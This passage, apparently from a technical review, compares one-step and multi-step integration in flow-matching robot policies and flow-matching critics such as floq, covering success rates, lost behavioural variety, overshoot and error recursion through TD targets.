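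The exceptions were mostly smaller models on long tasks. With a single step, the baseline fell from 68 to 54 per cent on one set of long tasks, but another small model rose from 35 to 44 per cent. Longer training tended to close the gap. Early in training, a model called FLOWER did better on long tasks with extra steps, but the difference had disappeared by the last checkpoint.

A single step made behaviour less varied. In a task with 24 valid ways past a set of obstacles, one large model used 19 of them with several steps and only 8 with one step. Three other models settled on a single route but still succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time, since a robot needs only one good route. The theory would predict the loss of variety, because in a single step from pure noise the starting number has little influence on which of several answers the model produces.

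### Why critics may differ from policies

A policy that imitates recorded actions has fixed targets, so it can fit them closely with enough training. Sujit and colleagues found that one integration step was most reliable in large, well-trained models. A critic never fits its targets in the same way, because TD targets keep changing. The floq network is also much smaller, with a few layers of 512 units, while the robot models have 450 million to 4.7 billion parameters.

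More steps do not always help when the fit is poor. When Sujit and colleagues trained one of the large models from random weights, it initially did about 20 points better with one step than with ten. *One Trajectory, Two Requirements* (2026) examines overshoot as a possible cause, which can also disrupt recovery in a critic. A step that is too long for the local slope of the velocity amplifies an error instead of shrinking it. With eight steps, this happens wherever the slope is below −16.

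Critics face a further problem because they train on their own output. A robot can see the result of a slightly wrong movement and correct it with its next action, but an error in a critic's value enters a TD target and carries over into later targets. Li and colleagues say this recursion is the main difference between flow-matching critics and ordinary flow models, which train on fixed data.

Policies can also tolerate larger errors than critics can. Sujit and colleagues found that one-step and ten-step actions could differ considerably with little effect on success, possibly because both were valid ways to do the task. A critic has only one correct average for each state and action, and in a long maze the values of two actions may differ by only a fraction of a point.

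For these reasons, the robot results are better evidence about reading values from a finished critic than about training one. In the 2025 experiments with floq, the number of steps mattered much more for the TD targets than for the values used to train the policy, which supports this distinction. Sujit and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could take less compute with one-step policies, because the gradient would pass through only one step, but they did not test this.
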